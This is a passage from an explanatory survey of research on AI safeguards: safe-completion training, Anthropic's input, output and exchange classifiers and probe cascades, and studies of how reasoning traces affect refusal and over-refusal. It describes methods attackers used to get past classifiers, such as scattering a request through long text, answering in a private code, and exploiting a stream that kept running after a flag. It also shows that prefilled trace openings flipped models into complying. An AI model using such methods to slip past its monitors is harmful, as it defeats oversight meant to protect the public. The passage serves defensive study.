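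In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made the model safer on dual-use prompts and left overall safety about the same on benign and malicious ones. GPT-5 was safer than o3 on all three kinds of prompt, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. The controlled comparison is better evidence for the method, but it shows a smaller improvement.

The controlled pair also showed a small loss of safety on malicious requests for help with illicit behaviour. A model that looks for something useful to say to a malicious user will sometimes say too much, a risk that a bare refusal avoids. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably mild.

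Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than a point in the controlled pair. But the scale gives a bare refusal the lowest score, so a refusal that adds safety advice scores higher by definition. The gains on benign and dual-use prompts were smaller. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, gave more independent support. Between three and five of them compared the responses to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

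| Models | Rated safe: refusal training | Rated safe: safe-completions | More helpful: refusal training | More helpful: safe-completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties.

When models trained on safe-completions gave unsafe responses, those responses were usually less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses could have caused moderate or serious harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. The models in the controlled pair were about equally safe on these prompts, and the one trained on safe-completions was about half a point more helpful.

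These figures don't account for legitimate experts who don't get the information they need. An answer that is safe for anyone to read has to withhold whatever the most dangerous reader could misuse, even if experts need it. GPT-5 answered the fireworks question by withholding every number and referring the user to the manufacturer's data, fire regulations and a licensed technician. A licensed technician who asked the question would still lack the numbers, even though an over-refusal test might count the response as a partial answer.

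The reward also scores one response at a time, but an attacker can combine several harmless-looking answers. OpenAI has since tried to address this with other safeguards, and reports that those for GPT-6 Astra take better account of context across conversations. OpenAI still aims for safe completions, and its *Safety overview* (2026) lists the safe completion of unsafe requests among Astra's improvements.

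### A monitor outside the model

A model trained on its outputs is still the only check on what it writes, so an attack that gets it to write something harmful meets no further obstacle. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) added separate classifiers to Anthropic's Claude, one for the user's input and one for the model's output.

They were mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks, attack methods that work on nearly every question in a field. Making a chemical or biological weapon takes many steps, and someone without training would need reliable, detailed help with most of them. A method that works on only one question is much less useful to that person than a universal jailbreak.

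The classifiers take their name from a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language that describes permitted and forbidden content. The one for chemical weapons allows explanations of how household chemicals behave and forbids help with obtaining restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues used a model without safety training to write permitted and forbidden requests and answers. They then translated and rephrased these examples, added known attacks, and fine-tuned Claude models on the results. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples without retraining the model that users talk to.

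### Scoring an unfinished answer

After every token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. In training, each answer has one label y, which is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Sharma and colleagues apply that label at every position:

L = λ · L_next + Σ_k BCE(y, p_k)

Here p_k is the estimate after k tokens, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a standard penalty for a probability far from the label. L_next, weighted by λ, is the ordinary penalty for mispredicting the next token, and it helps keep the classifier from fitting its examples too closely.

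When the estimate passes a threshold, the software stops the answer. It can't retract that decision, because the user never receives the text that might have shown the alarm to be false. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the estimates after three successive sentences would be 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The classifier would correctly rate the full answer harmless, but the software stops it after the second sentence.

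Sharma and colleagues therefore train the classifier on its highest estimate so far:

p_k = max over j ≤ k of σ(z_j)

z_j is the classifier's raw score at token j. An unjustified peak now counts against the classifier for the rest of a harmless answer, so it learns to raise its estimate only when it is confident. The drawback is that only the highest-scoring token affects the training update, which can make training unstable. Sharma and colleagues begin with the separate estimates and shift gradually to the maximum over the first three-quarters of training.

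### What the first system achieved

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarded by classifiers, and about 183 took an active part. They spent an estimated 4,700 hours on it, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a method that got the prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Sharma and colleagues, no attack got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a public service.

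One participant had appeared to succeed on every question. Sharma and colleagues traced this to a fault in the deployment, which let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. That is roughly a hundred words, enough for the most useful part of a short procedure. The classifier had worked, but the stream hadn't stopped. (Anthropic later wrote that its bug bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak.)

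An improved version, which protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons, was much more practical. It cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to under 5%, and raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points. The increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions.

The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, but the output classifier, which reads the answers, probably accounted for less than one percentage point of that. Both classifiers came from the same small Claude model, and in the traffic that Sharma and colleagues used for their estimate, the average input was 19,323 tokens long and the average output 607.

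The input classifier also stopped most of the attacks. On a sample of queries from the bug bounty programme, 14% succeeded against Claude's safety training alone, 2% once Anthropic added the prototype's input classifier, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The output classifier therefore stopped three-quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier. It might also have caught many of those the input classifier blocked, so these figures don't show how well it would do alone.

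Stopping an answer doesn't help if the user has already received the harmful part. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 10,000 attempted attacks by cutting each answer at the token where the output classifier would have stopped it. Another model judged 117 of the shortened answers harmful, so the system acted too late in 1.17% of all attempts. The share must be higher among the answers that the output classifier stopped, since the input classifier blocked some attacks before the model had written anything. Another 3.3% of attempts were never blocked, so the total failure rate was no more than about 4.5%.

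How much a partial leak matters depends on how much help the attacker needs. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a project of N steps, all of which must succeed. The attacker completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with half the detail. Based on their best participant, they assume that an attacker gets full detail for 60% of the steps and half the detail for the others. The chance of completing one step is then

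0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

For 20 steps, the chance of success is 0.77²⁰, or about 0.5%, compared with 36% for someone using an unguarded model. This probably overstates the protection in one respect, because a real attacker can ask follow-up questions and correct mistakes. The calculation still explains why Anthropic can tolerate an occasional late stop more easily than a universal jailbreak. The argument doesn't apply to requests where one short answer is enough to cause all the harm.

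### Reading the question and the answer together

Further testing found a weakness in judging inputs and outputs separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scattered a harmful request through a long, innocent-looking text and had the model reassemble it. Others got the model to answer in a private code, so the output looked harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the question.

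Such disguises also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 49% under one attack of this kind and 32.3% under another. An attacker might therefore get a detailed but wrong answer. However, the loss varied considerably, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find disguises that weaken the model less.

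One remedy is an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then checks the answer together with the prompt, in batches of tokens, as the model writes. It can therefore recognise a coded answer from the instructions that set up the code. Compared with separate input and output classifiers, it more than halved the rate at which testers found serious vulnerabilities. It also used 50% more compute, because a larger model had to read the outputs.

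This result complicates the case for judging the output alone. The text that reaches the user may be what matters, but a monitor sometimes can't interpret that text without the user's question.

### A cheap check on everything

A cascade reduces the cost by giving every exchange a cheap check and sending only the suspicious ones to a better classifier. If the expensive classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the cheap one costs c, and a share f of exchanges goes on to the expensive one, the average cost is

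cost = c + f

The first-stage classifier in Anthropic's original cascade used a third as much compute as the second-stage classifier and passed on about 10% of traffic to it. The cascade therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the second-stage classifier on all traffic, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that.

A false alarm from the first classifier, which uses less compute than the second, adds some computing time but doesn't cause a refusal, so developers can set its threshold low. They have good reason to, because an attack that the first classifier misses never reaches the second. If the first catches 95% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those it receives, the cascade catches only about 90%.

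Most of the remaining compute went to the first check, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe, which reads activations that Claude computes anyway. They estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The probe uses so little compute that almost all of the total comes from the more compute-intensive classifier. The probe sent 5.5% of traffic to that classifier, for an average of 0.055 units, about one-eighth of the first cascade's average.

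For exchanges that the probe passes on, the system combines the scores of both classifiers:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

The probe's score still counts because the probe and the compute-heavy classifier make different mistakes. In tests on recorded attacks, their scores agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers, and combining the probe with the compute-heavy classifier worked better than using either alone.

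### Letting a harmless opening count as harmless

Training a probe on unfinished answers can make it overestimate the risk of harmless text. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry lesson, and then one turns to making a weapon. If the label for the whole conversation applies to every token, the shared opening counts once as harmful and once as harmless. Ordinary training would then push the probe's estimate of the probability that the opening is harmful towards 50%.

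Cunningham and colleagues change the training in two ways. First they average the probe's raw score over the latest M tokens, with M set to 16:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−M+1}) / M

If fifteen tokens score −4 and one alarming word scores +8, the average is −3.25, so the word alone doesn't set off an alarm. In operation, the software uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it then has to store only one number. Averaging slightly delays justified alarms, and other streaming classifiers need some delay too.

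They then weight each token's error by how harmful the probe considers that point in the text:

L = Σ_t w_t · BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), where w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_j exp(z̄_j / τ)

A small τ concentrates the training on the highest scores, and a large one spreads it evenly. Cunningham and colleagues set τ to 1. Suppose a harmful conversation has 100 harmless tokens with an average score of −4, followed by 20 harmful ones at +4. With equal weights, the harmless tokens would be 83% of the training signal. With τ at 1, they are less than 0.2%, so the probe can rate the opening harmless with almost no penalty.

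In a conversation that stays harmless, the same formula gives the most weight to the passage the probe scored as most harmful. It therefore penalizes confident false alarms heavily, which suits a system where a single alarm can stop the answer. Each of the two changes reduced the success rate of attacks, and using both reduced it most.

The training also changes what the score means. Sharma and colleagues trained their classifier to predict from an early part of the answer whether the whole would be harmful, while the probe's score doesn't have to rise until harm appears. That should block fewer harmless answers, but it leaves less chance to stop a harmful one before it reaches the dangerous part.

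### How well the successor works

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted a vulnerability as high-risk if an attack got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons.

| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
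| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.038% |
| First cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.050% |

The cascade accounts for only part of the drop from 150 to 27.8, because a newer version of the more compute-intensive classifier used a third as much compute by itself. According to Anthropic, the final system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

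Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found no universal jailbreak. The only high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. These results are encouraging, but finding only one vulnerability could be partly luck, since 198,000 queries would have turned up only between three and four at the rate for separate classifiers. Bounty participants had found no universal jailbreak for the first cascade that drew fully detailed answers to all eight questions, but expert attackers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

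Anthropic measured the 0.05% refusal rate on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a shadow deployment, which records what a system would refuse without affecting users. Anthropic describes this as an 87% reduction from 0.38%, but the earlier system had different rules and thresholds. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison with separate classifiers, the reduction is about a third.

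An average over all traffic also doesn't show who gets refused. A virologist may ask about virology all day, though most people never do. Anthropic says in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page for its most capable public models, that their safeguards are intentionally broad and cover a large fraction of biology questions that could serve good or bad ends. It advises against using these models for professional biology research or drug development.

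### What happens when a stream stops

Anthropic's API for Claude returns a classifier's refusal as a successful response, not an error. The stream ends with the stop reason "refusal" and usually a category such as cyber or biological harm. Anthropic warns that a monitoring system that counts only errors will miss these refusals.

The developer must then remove or reword the message that caused the refusal, or clear the history. Anthropic says the refusals will otherwise continue. This makes sense for a classifier that reads the whole exchange, because the flagged text would still be part of it. The cause may not be something the user typed, because the checks in the Fable models also cover memory, files, web search results and anything else the model reads.

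Retrying a refused request on the same model usually produces another refusal, so Anthropic recommends trying a different model. For most Claude models with these classifiers, developers can have Anthropic's servers do this automatically within the same request. They can list up to three fallback models or let Anthropic choose one based on the type of refusal. In the Claude apps, switching is on by default. If the Fable safeguards block a biology question, the app sends it to Claude Opus 5 and tells the user which model answered.

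Anthropic matches the safeguards to what each model can do, so a request that is too risky for Fable may be acceptable for a less capable model. If that model answers instead, a false alarm lowers the quality of the answer somewhat, but the user still gets one. This makes broad classifiers easier to justify, much as passing suspicious exchanges to a better classifier makes a sensitive first check practical. Some requests have no fallback model, such as those that try to extract the model's hidden reasoning.

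Switching models also adds expense, because each model keeps its own cache of the conversation and the new model has to build one from scratch. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a refund for that expense. Once a conversation has switched, later requests that allow fallback normally go straight to the second model for about an hour, which avoids repeating a refusal on every turn.

If the classifier interrupts a streamed answer, the fallback model continues from the text the user has already received. Without streaming, the software drops the partial answer and the fallback model starts over. Continuing keeps the stream coherent, but the fallback model then starts from another model's partial answer, much like the prefilled answers on which Qi and colleagues found older chat models weakest. Claude Opus has its own safety systems, which can block the request again.

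## When the outcome is settled, and whether more thinking improves it

Checking a request during the trace helps only if the outcome is still open. If it stays open until late in the trace, deciding at the end of the prompt forgoes useful reasoning. Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about when the outcome is settled. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the trace influences whether a model refuses, while Ri and colleagues can usually predict the outcome from the trace's first token. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which prompts they studied and what they measured.

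### Resampling a trace

Both papers rely on resampling, which means cutting a trace at some point and having the model write the rest many times. After the cut, the model can either resume its reasoning or answer at once. These options measure different things:

V = P(refusal | trace so far, the model keeps reasoning)

C = P(refusal | trace so far, the model answers now)

V is the forecast probability that the trace will end in a refusal, and C is the probability that the model would refuse if stopped now. V − C is how much the remaining reasoning is expected to change the chance of a refusal. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) use the terms verdict and commitment for the corresponding probabilities of a correct answer in mathematics.

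### Different traces for the same prompt

Yamaguchi and colleagues collected 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts from five test sets. They added 500 more borderline prompts for their first experiment, because some models refused nearly everything in the original set. Four open models each wrote five traces per prompt and five responses per trace. A grading model then scored each response for compliance:

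score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

Refusal is rated 0 or 1, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1, so a refusal gets an overall score of 0 and a detailed, convincing harmful answer gets 1.

Suppose a prompt has two traces, and every response to the first scores 0 while every response to the second scores 1. The standard deviation of all the scores together is 0.5, but within each trace it is 0. The trace has then determined the outcome. These are the averages across prompts:

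| Model | Standard deviation for a given prompt | For a given prompt and trace | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 | 93% |

Fixing the trace removed about half of the variation in the DeepSeek models and almost all of it in GPT-OSS-20B. Part of the reduction comes from sample size, because five scores vary less on average than 25 scores from the same source. If a model complied with a prompt one time in ten regardless of the trace, the expected standard deviation would be about 0.28 for 25 responses and 0.17 for five. Sample size alone would then produce a 38% reduction, so the Qwen3-8B average is weak evidence that the trace influences the outcome.

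Individual prompts give stronger evidence. For some, the 25 responses were a fairly even mix of refusal and compliance, yet the five responses from the same trace nearly always agreed. If each response were an independent coin flip, the responses would agree within all five traces for about one prompt in a million. Yamaguchi and colleagues found dozens of these mixed prompts with consistent traces, too many to explain by chance.

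Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the Llama-based DeepSeek model in *Beyond a Single Direction*. They found that the model's refusals were harder to overturn when its own reasoning trace stayed in the context.

### How much depends on the first sentence

To find out which part of the trace matters, Yamaguchi and colleagues took 32 of these divided prompts for each of two models. They cut the traces after every sentence and let the model resume reasoning ten times from each cut. In the Llama-based DeepSeek model, the variation fell sharply within the first few sentences, often after the first one. In GPT-OSS-20B, it fell gradually throughout the trace.

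They then prefilled opening sentences into the DeepSeek model's trace. For a request about identity theft, one opening had the model "trying to figure out" how someone might do it, and the average compliance score over 15 continuations was 0.98. When the opening instead said that someone was asking how to do it, the score was 0.00. The same two openings produced scores of 1.00 and 0.13 in the Qwen-based DeepSeek model, which learned from the same teacher.

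Other prompts showed a similar tendency. The model usually refused after an opening that described the request as coming from a user, and complied more often after one that treated the task as the model's own. There were exceptions, and small changes in wording could change the score a lot. This resembles shallow safety alignment in chat models, except that the words that determine the outcome come at the start of the trace.

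Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that training by imitation may be responsible. The DeepSeek models learned to copy a larger model's traces, and may have learned to write text that looks like deliberation without learning to deliberate. GPT-OSS-20B went through reinforcement learning and deliberative alignment, but it is also more than twice as large, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

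The two models were also tested on different prompts, because each was given the ones on which its own traces reached different outcomes. The published examples for DeepSeek are plainly harmful, while those for GPT-OSS-20B are closer to borderline and include a request for a social media post arguing that surrogacy should be banned. GPT-OSS-20B may have settled more slowly partly because its prompts were harder to judge.

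### Predicting refusal from the first token

Ri and colleagues studied Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They chose difficult prompts because the better models rarely fail on standard ones. The 2,500 harmful prompts included 2,000 disguised requests from WildJailbreak. The 2,885 harmless prompts came from sets designed to provoke needless refusals, and the researchers added more harmless prompts to train the probe. They used a vote of four safety classifiers to decide whether each response was a refusal.

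The probe used the model's last-layer activations at the first token of the trace to predict whether the model would refuse or comply, with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95. It did well on harmful and harmless prompts separately, so it wasn't just detecting dangerous topics. With a threshold for yes-or-no predictions, its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliances, was between 76% and 88%. A similar classifier given only the text of the first token did little better than chance.

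The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near its end. To follow it through the trace, Ri and colleagues compared the activations of traces that ended in refusal with those that ended in compliance:

J(t) = ‖μ_R(t) − μ_C(t)‖² / S(t)

Here μ_R and μ_C are the average activations of the two groups at point t, and S is the total variance within the groups. J was high at the first token, fell through the middle of the trace and rose again at the end. The same pattern appeared in five other models, including one with 32 billion parameters. Activations in the middle of a trace also encode whatever the model is discussing there, so J could fall without the outcome becoming uncertain.

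### What the rest of the trace changes

Next, Ri and colleagues cut traces at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of their length and generated eight responses from each cut. If q is the share of refusals among the eight, the continuation variance is the average over traces of

4q(1 − q)

Continuation variance is 0 when all the responses agree and 1 when they split evenly. Eight coin flips would give 0.875 on average. In every model, it was below 0.2 at the first cut and fell further at later cuts. Ri and colleagues conclude that later reasoning mostly completes what the opening began.

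But in this test the model answers immediately after the cut, so the test measures C, not V. The model would answer consistently if stopped 20% of the way through, but it might give a different answer at the end. A trace could produce eight compliant responses at 20% and eight refusals at 100%, and its continuation variance would be 0 at both points.

Another test looked at what the trace does when it appears to change direction. Three frontier models labeled each sentence in traces from 500 prompts as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Only 15% to 34% of traces contained a change from one leaning to the other. For each change, Ri and colleagues generated 100 responses from a cut before it and 100 from a cut after it, and calculated

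Δ = s · (q_after − q_before)

where s is +1 for a change towards refusal and −1 for a change towards compliance. A positive Δ means the outcome moved in the direction the text suggested.

Between 71% and 92% of the changes had no statistically significant effect on the outcome, and Ri and colleagues call these performative. About three-quarters of all changes came when at least 95% of responses already agreed. A legal worry can therefore appear in a trace, be dismissed and reappear without altering what the model will do. Of the changes that did have a significant effect, 87% to 98% moved the outcome in the expected direction, so real deliberation occurs but is uncommon.

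The text affects the outcome somewhat more than these percentages suggest. With 100 responses on each side, a rise in refusals from 50% to 60% would usually not be statistically significant, but it would matter to a service handling many such requests.

### Why both results can be true

Ri and colleagues averaged over all their prompts, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues ran the sentence-by-sentence test only on prompts whose outcome varied from trace to trace. An average can be low even when the outcome is still open for a sizable group of prompts. If the outcome were settled for 90% of prompts and a coin flip for the other 10%, the continuation variance would be 0.1 × 0.875, or about 0.09. An average just below 0.2 is consistent with more than a fifth of prompts being coin flips.

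The probe leaves similar room for the trace to affect the outcome, since its balanced accuracy implies an error rate of 12% to 24%, averaged over refusals and compliances. However, the averages in Yamaguchi and colleagues' first experiment show that outcomes varied little for most prompts. GPT-OSS-20B's standard deviation was only 0.045 before they fixed the trace. The model therefore reaches the same outcome for most requests whichever trace it writes, but for a minority the trace determines the outcome, and in the distilled models its first sentence is often enough to do so.

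That minority probably includes many of the ambiguous requests that developers want models to deliberate about. But a split between traces isn't necessarily a sign of careful reasoning. The identity theft request wasn't ambiguous, and the DeepSeek model's answer still depended on how its trace happened to begin.

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) found in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* that the outcome also becomes easier to predict as the trace proceeds. Their models had learned long reasoning mainly from mathematics and science problems and had no further safety training. Using only harmful prompts, they trained a linear probe on the activations at the end of complete traces and applied it to unfinished ones. The probe's F1 score, which combines the share of safe responses it finds with the share of its "safe" predictions that are correct, rose steadily from about 50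 before the trace to between 75 and 80 at the end. A classifier that guessed at random in proportion to the classes would score about 27. Chan and colleagues judged that reliable prediction required about half of the trace.

Activations predicted the response better than the words did. The probe beat GPT-4.1 and seven computer science graduate students who read the traces. The students who had studied labeled examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they picked up on irrelevant features such as length. Chan and colleagues warn that the activations may correlate with the outcome without causing it.

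### Predictable doesn't mean useless

In the ROT13 example, o1 decoded the request before refusing it. If a model always decodes such messages, recognises the harmful ones and refuses them, a probe that had learned this could predict the refusal from the first token, but the model would still need the trace to read the message. The probe predicts V, which already accounts for the effect of the reasoning to come.

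Zhou and colleagues prove the general point. An exact forecast of the final outcome has no predictable drift, meaning that its expected next value is always its current value:

E[V_{t+1} | trace up to t] = V_t

This is true whether the reasoning helps, harms or does nothing. In their example, two traces each have a 50% chance of ending with a correct answer. If the model stopped now, it would be right 75% of the time in the first and 25% in the second. Stopping would therefore raise accuracy in the first trace and lower it in the second, but the forecast is the same for both.

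They also separated the two quantities experimentally. At 90 points where a small DeepSeek model already had the right answer to a mathematics problem, they inserted a sentence stating that the answer was wrong and giving a different one. The model was then right only 32.2% of the time when it had to answer immediately, but 93.6% of the time when it could keep reasoning, almost as often as without the insertion. The final outcome was as predictable as before, but it depended on the reasoning that followed. Refusal may work differently, because a model can't check a safety judgment as it can check a calculation.

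Models also settle early on tasks other than refusal. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that on a range of reasoning tasks, models often settle on an answer in a single step well before the trace ends. Stopping there shortened traces by up to 55% with little loss of performance, though the reasoning up to that step still produced the answer. By contrast, in *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes read a model's decision to use a tool from its activations before it had written any reasoning. When they altered those activations and the decision changed, the model often justified the new decision in its trace instead of resisting it.

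To find out whether thinking is useful, researchers need to compare what a model does with and without it.

### Turning thinking off, or forcing more of it

Ri and colleagues compared refusals with thinking on and off, generating 32 responses to each prompt in each mode. For each mode, they labeled a prompt as refused if more than half of the responses were refusals. Depending on the model and the kind of prompt, 70% to 97% of prompts had the same label in both modes.

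Thinking changed up to 30% of outcomes, a large effect for something that supposedly only rationalises a decision. But the changes didn't make the models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with both kinds, and GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both. No model improved on both attack success and over-refusal. A more sensitive measure, which counted any shift in the refusal rate, gave similar results, though Phi-4-Reasoning was a mild exception.

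Similarly, longer traces generally raised compliance in the same three models but raised refusal in GPT-OSS-20B. Forcing the models to continue past their natural stopping point made little further difference.

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeChain*, had earlier found a stranger pattern in six distilled DeepSeek-R1 models. They compared the normal trace with three alternatives:

- ZeroThink prefills an empty trace.
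- LessThink prefills one short sentence saying that the model can answer without much thought.
- MoreThink prevents the model from closing its trace, sometimes adding "Wait", until it has tried ten times or written 10,000 tokens.

The figures below are safe responses:

| Model and test | Normal | ZeroThink | LessThink | MoreThink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, StrongReject | 19.2% | 95.2% | 71.2% | 31.0% |
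| 8B, StrongReject | 46.6% | 99.7% | 98.1% | 61.3% |
| 70B, StrongReject | 55.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 86.9% |
| 8B, WildJailbreak | 48.8% | 96.8% | 70.8% | 52.0% |
| 70B, WildJailbreak | 67.2% | 98.8% | 94.8% | 73.6% |

Both no thinking and forced longer thinking were safer than default thinking. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model with an empty trace follows its initial tendency to be cautious, while a very long trace gives it room to revise its decision. If so, a trace of normal length can lead the model away from refusing and end before the model corrects this. They didn't test this explanation directly.

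They also noticed that unsafe responses tended to be longer than safe ones. Long reasoning doesn't seem to be the cause, because making the same models think for longer made them safer. Zhou and colleagues describe a similar pattern in mathematics. Longer traces are less accurate, mainly because easy problems finish early. In the traces still running, the answers stayed as good or improved as the reasoning continued.

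Jiang and colleagues used only harmful prompts, so their results can't show whether the models with empty traces recognised harm or were just more likely to refuse anything sensitive. Ri and colleagues' results give some reason to suspect the latter, since turning thinking off made three of their four models refuse harmless requests more often too.

Training on safe traces improved safety less than training on safe answers without traces. Jiang and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter model answer 50,000 prompts five times each. They kept one response, with its trace, for each of 40,000 prompts whose five responses were all safe. Training on these raised the 7-billion-parameter model's share of safe responses on StrongReject from 36.4% to 53.4% and left its score on a coding test unchanged at about 39%. Training on GPT-3.5's safe answers to the same prompts, without traces, raised the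 share of safe responses to 95.2% but cut the coding score to 14.5%.

### Whether safety methods make the trace more useful

Ri and colleagues tested nine published defences to see whether any reduced both kinds of error. Three work during generation and need no training. PSR pauses every 32 tokens, prompts the model to check whether its text is harmful, and rewrites the passage if so. SafeRemind inserts a reminder when the model's next-word predictions suddenly become more certain, and the third uses SAFEPATH's opening phrase without its training. The other six train the model, mostly on examples of safety reasoning.

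The table includes an extra measure, the gap, which is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. A model that refuses everything or refuses nothing has a gap of 0, and a perfect model has a gap of 100 points.

| Method | Qwen3-8B: attack success | Over-refusal | Gap | GPT-OSS-20B: attack success | Over-refusal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 6.0% | 7.1 | 26.5% | 44.9% | 28.6 |
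| PSR | 86.9% | 6.1% | 7.0 | 29.8% | 42.7% | 27.5 |
| SafeRemind | 80.8% | 11.0% | 8.2 | 21.3% | 49.2% | 29.5 |
| SAFEPATH, untrained | 68.2% | 13.5% | 18.3 | 22.5% | 48.8% | 28.7 |
| STAR-1 | 41.0% | 45.5% | 13.5 | 71.7% | 14.8% | 13.5 |
| SafeKey | 56.3% | 28.0% | 15.7 | 71.0% | 19.4% | 9.6 |
| R1-ACT | 57.0% | 37.8% | 5.2 | 54.6% | 46.7% | −1.3 |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9% | 44.6% | 24.5 | 18.8% | 52.3% | 28.9 |
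| RAPO | 34.7% | 35.0% | 30.3 | 44.0% | 67.5% | −11.5 |
| STAIR | 53.8% | 45.3% | 0.9 | 26.4% | 68.6% | 5.0 |

No method reduced both errors in any of the four models, and Ri and colleagues conclude that the defences mostly trade harmful compliance for over-refusal. That conclusion is fair for GPT-OSS-20B, where no method widened the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests by more than a point. After RAPO, the model refused harmless requests more often than harmful ones.

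The results for Qwen3-8B are more favourable. RAPO and ThinkSafe greatly increased over-refusal, but increased refusals of harmful requests by much more. To match RAPO's attack success rate by refusing at random, the model would have had to refuse about 62% of harmless requests, compared with RAPO's 35%. Some of this improvement may come from a lower threshold for refusing, because a model that refuses almost nothing will show little difference between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, however well it can recognise harm.

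The test may also understate how well some methods can work, because Ri and colleagues kept each method's original data and training settings for every model, whereas a developer would tune the method to the model. They also had to adapt RAPO to GPT-OSS-20B's format.

The methods didn't give the reasoning more influence over the outcome either. All three that work during generation reduced the number of effective changes of direction per trace by more than 60% in Olmo and Phi-4-Reasoning. Training on the model's own traces, as ThinkSafe does, made effective changes rarer and left the outcome about as predictable from the first token as before. Training on another model's traces, as STAR-1 does, made the outcome less predictable at the start, but effective changes stayed about as common. Imitating good safety reasoning doesn't seem to be enough to produce traces that can correct a bad first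 inclination.

### Larger models and other outcomes

Most of this evidence comes from open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, and the effect of thinking may change with size. *SafeRBench* (2025) compared Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, and reports that thinking made the smallest model riskier, mid-sized models safer, and the 235-billion-parameter model riskier again. Results from an 8-billion-parameter model therefore may not hold for a frontier one.

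There is some evidence that thinking helps larger models with requests whose purpose isn't stated. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including closed ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. When a model had to infer a harmful aim, more reasoning effort led to more refusals, although it cost more and many unsafe responses remained. Supporters of deliberation expect the trace to matter most for this kind of request.

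Developers could settle the question for their own models, but the figures they publish often don't. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports harmless responses to 96.65% of harmful requests and an over-refusal rate of 0.59%. Both error rates are far lower than in Ri and colleagues' tests, though Anthropic's prompts were easier. Anthropic averages the results with thinking on and off, so the card doesn't show which setting was safer.

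Refusal is also a narrow measure of what thinking achieves. Ri and colleagues label every response as a refusal or a compliance. If a model used its trace to replace a dangerous procedure for mixing cleaning products with a short warning, they would label both versions compliance, even though the thinking had prevented the harm. Yamaguchi and colleagues' score can capture part of this difference, because vague answers score lower than specific ones, but they didn't test models trained to give the safest useful answer.

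## Where a model that recognises harm fails to refuse

Models often comply with requests that they can identify as harmful. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) scored open-weight models on whether they recognised a harm and whether they gave guidance for causing it. The models recognised the harm and still helped in 4% of cases involving human trafficking, 53% involving scientific fraud and 79% involving surveillance. Some of this help may be reasonable, since monitoring a workplace can be legal, and a model can object to a practice without treating all information about it as forbidden.

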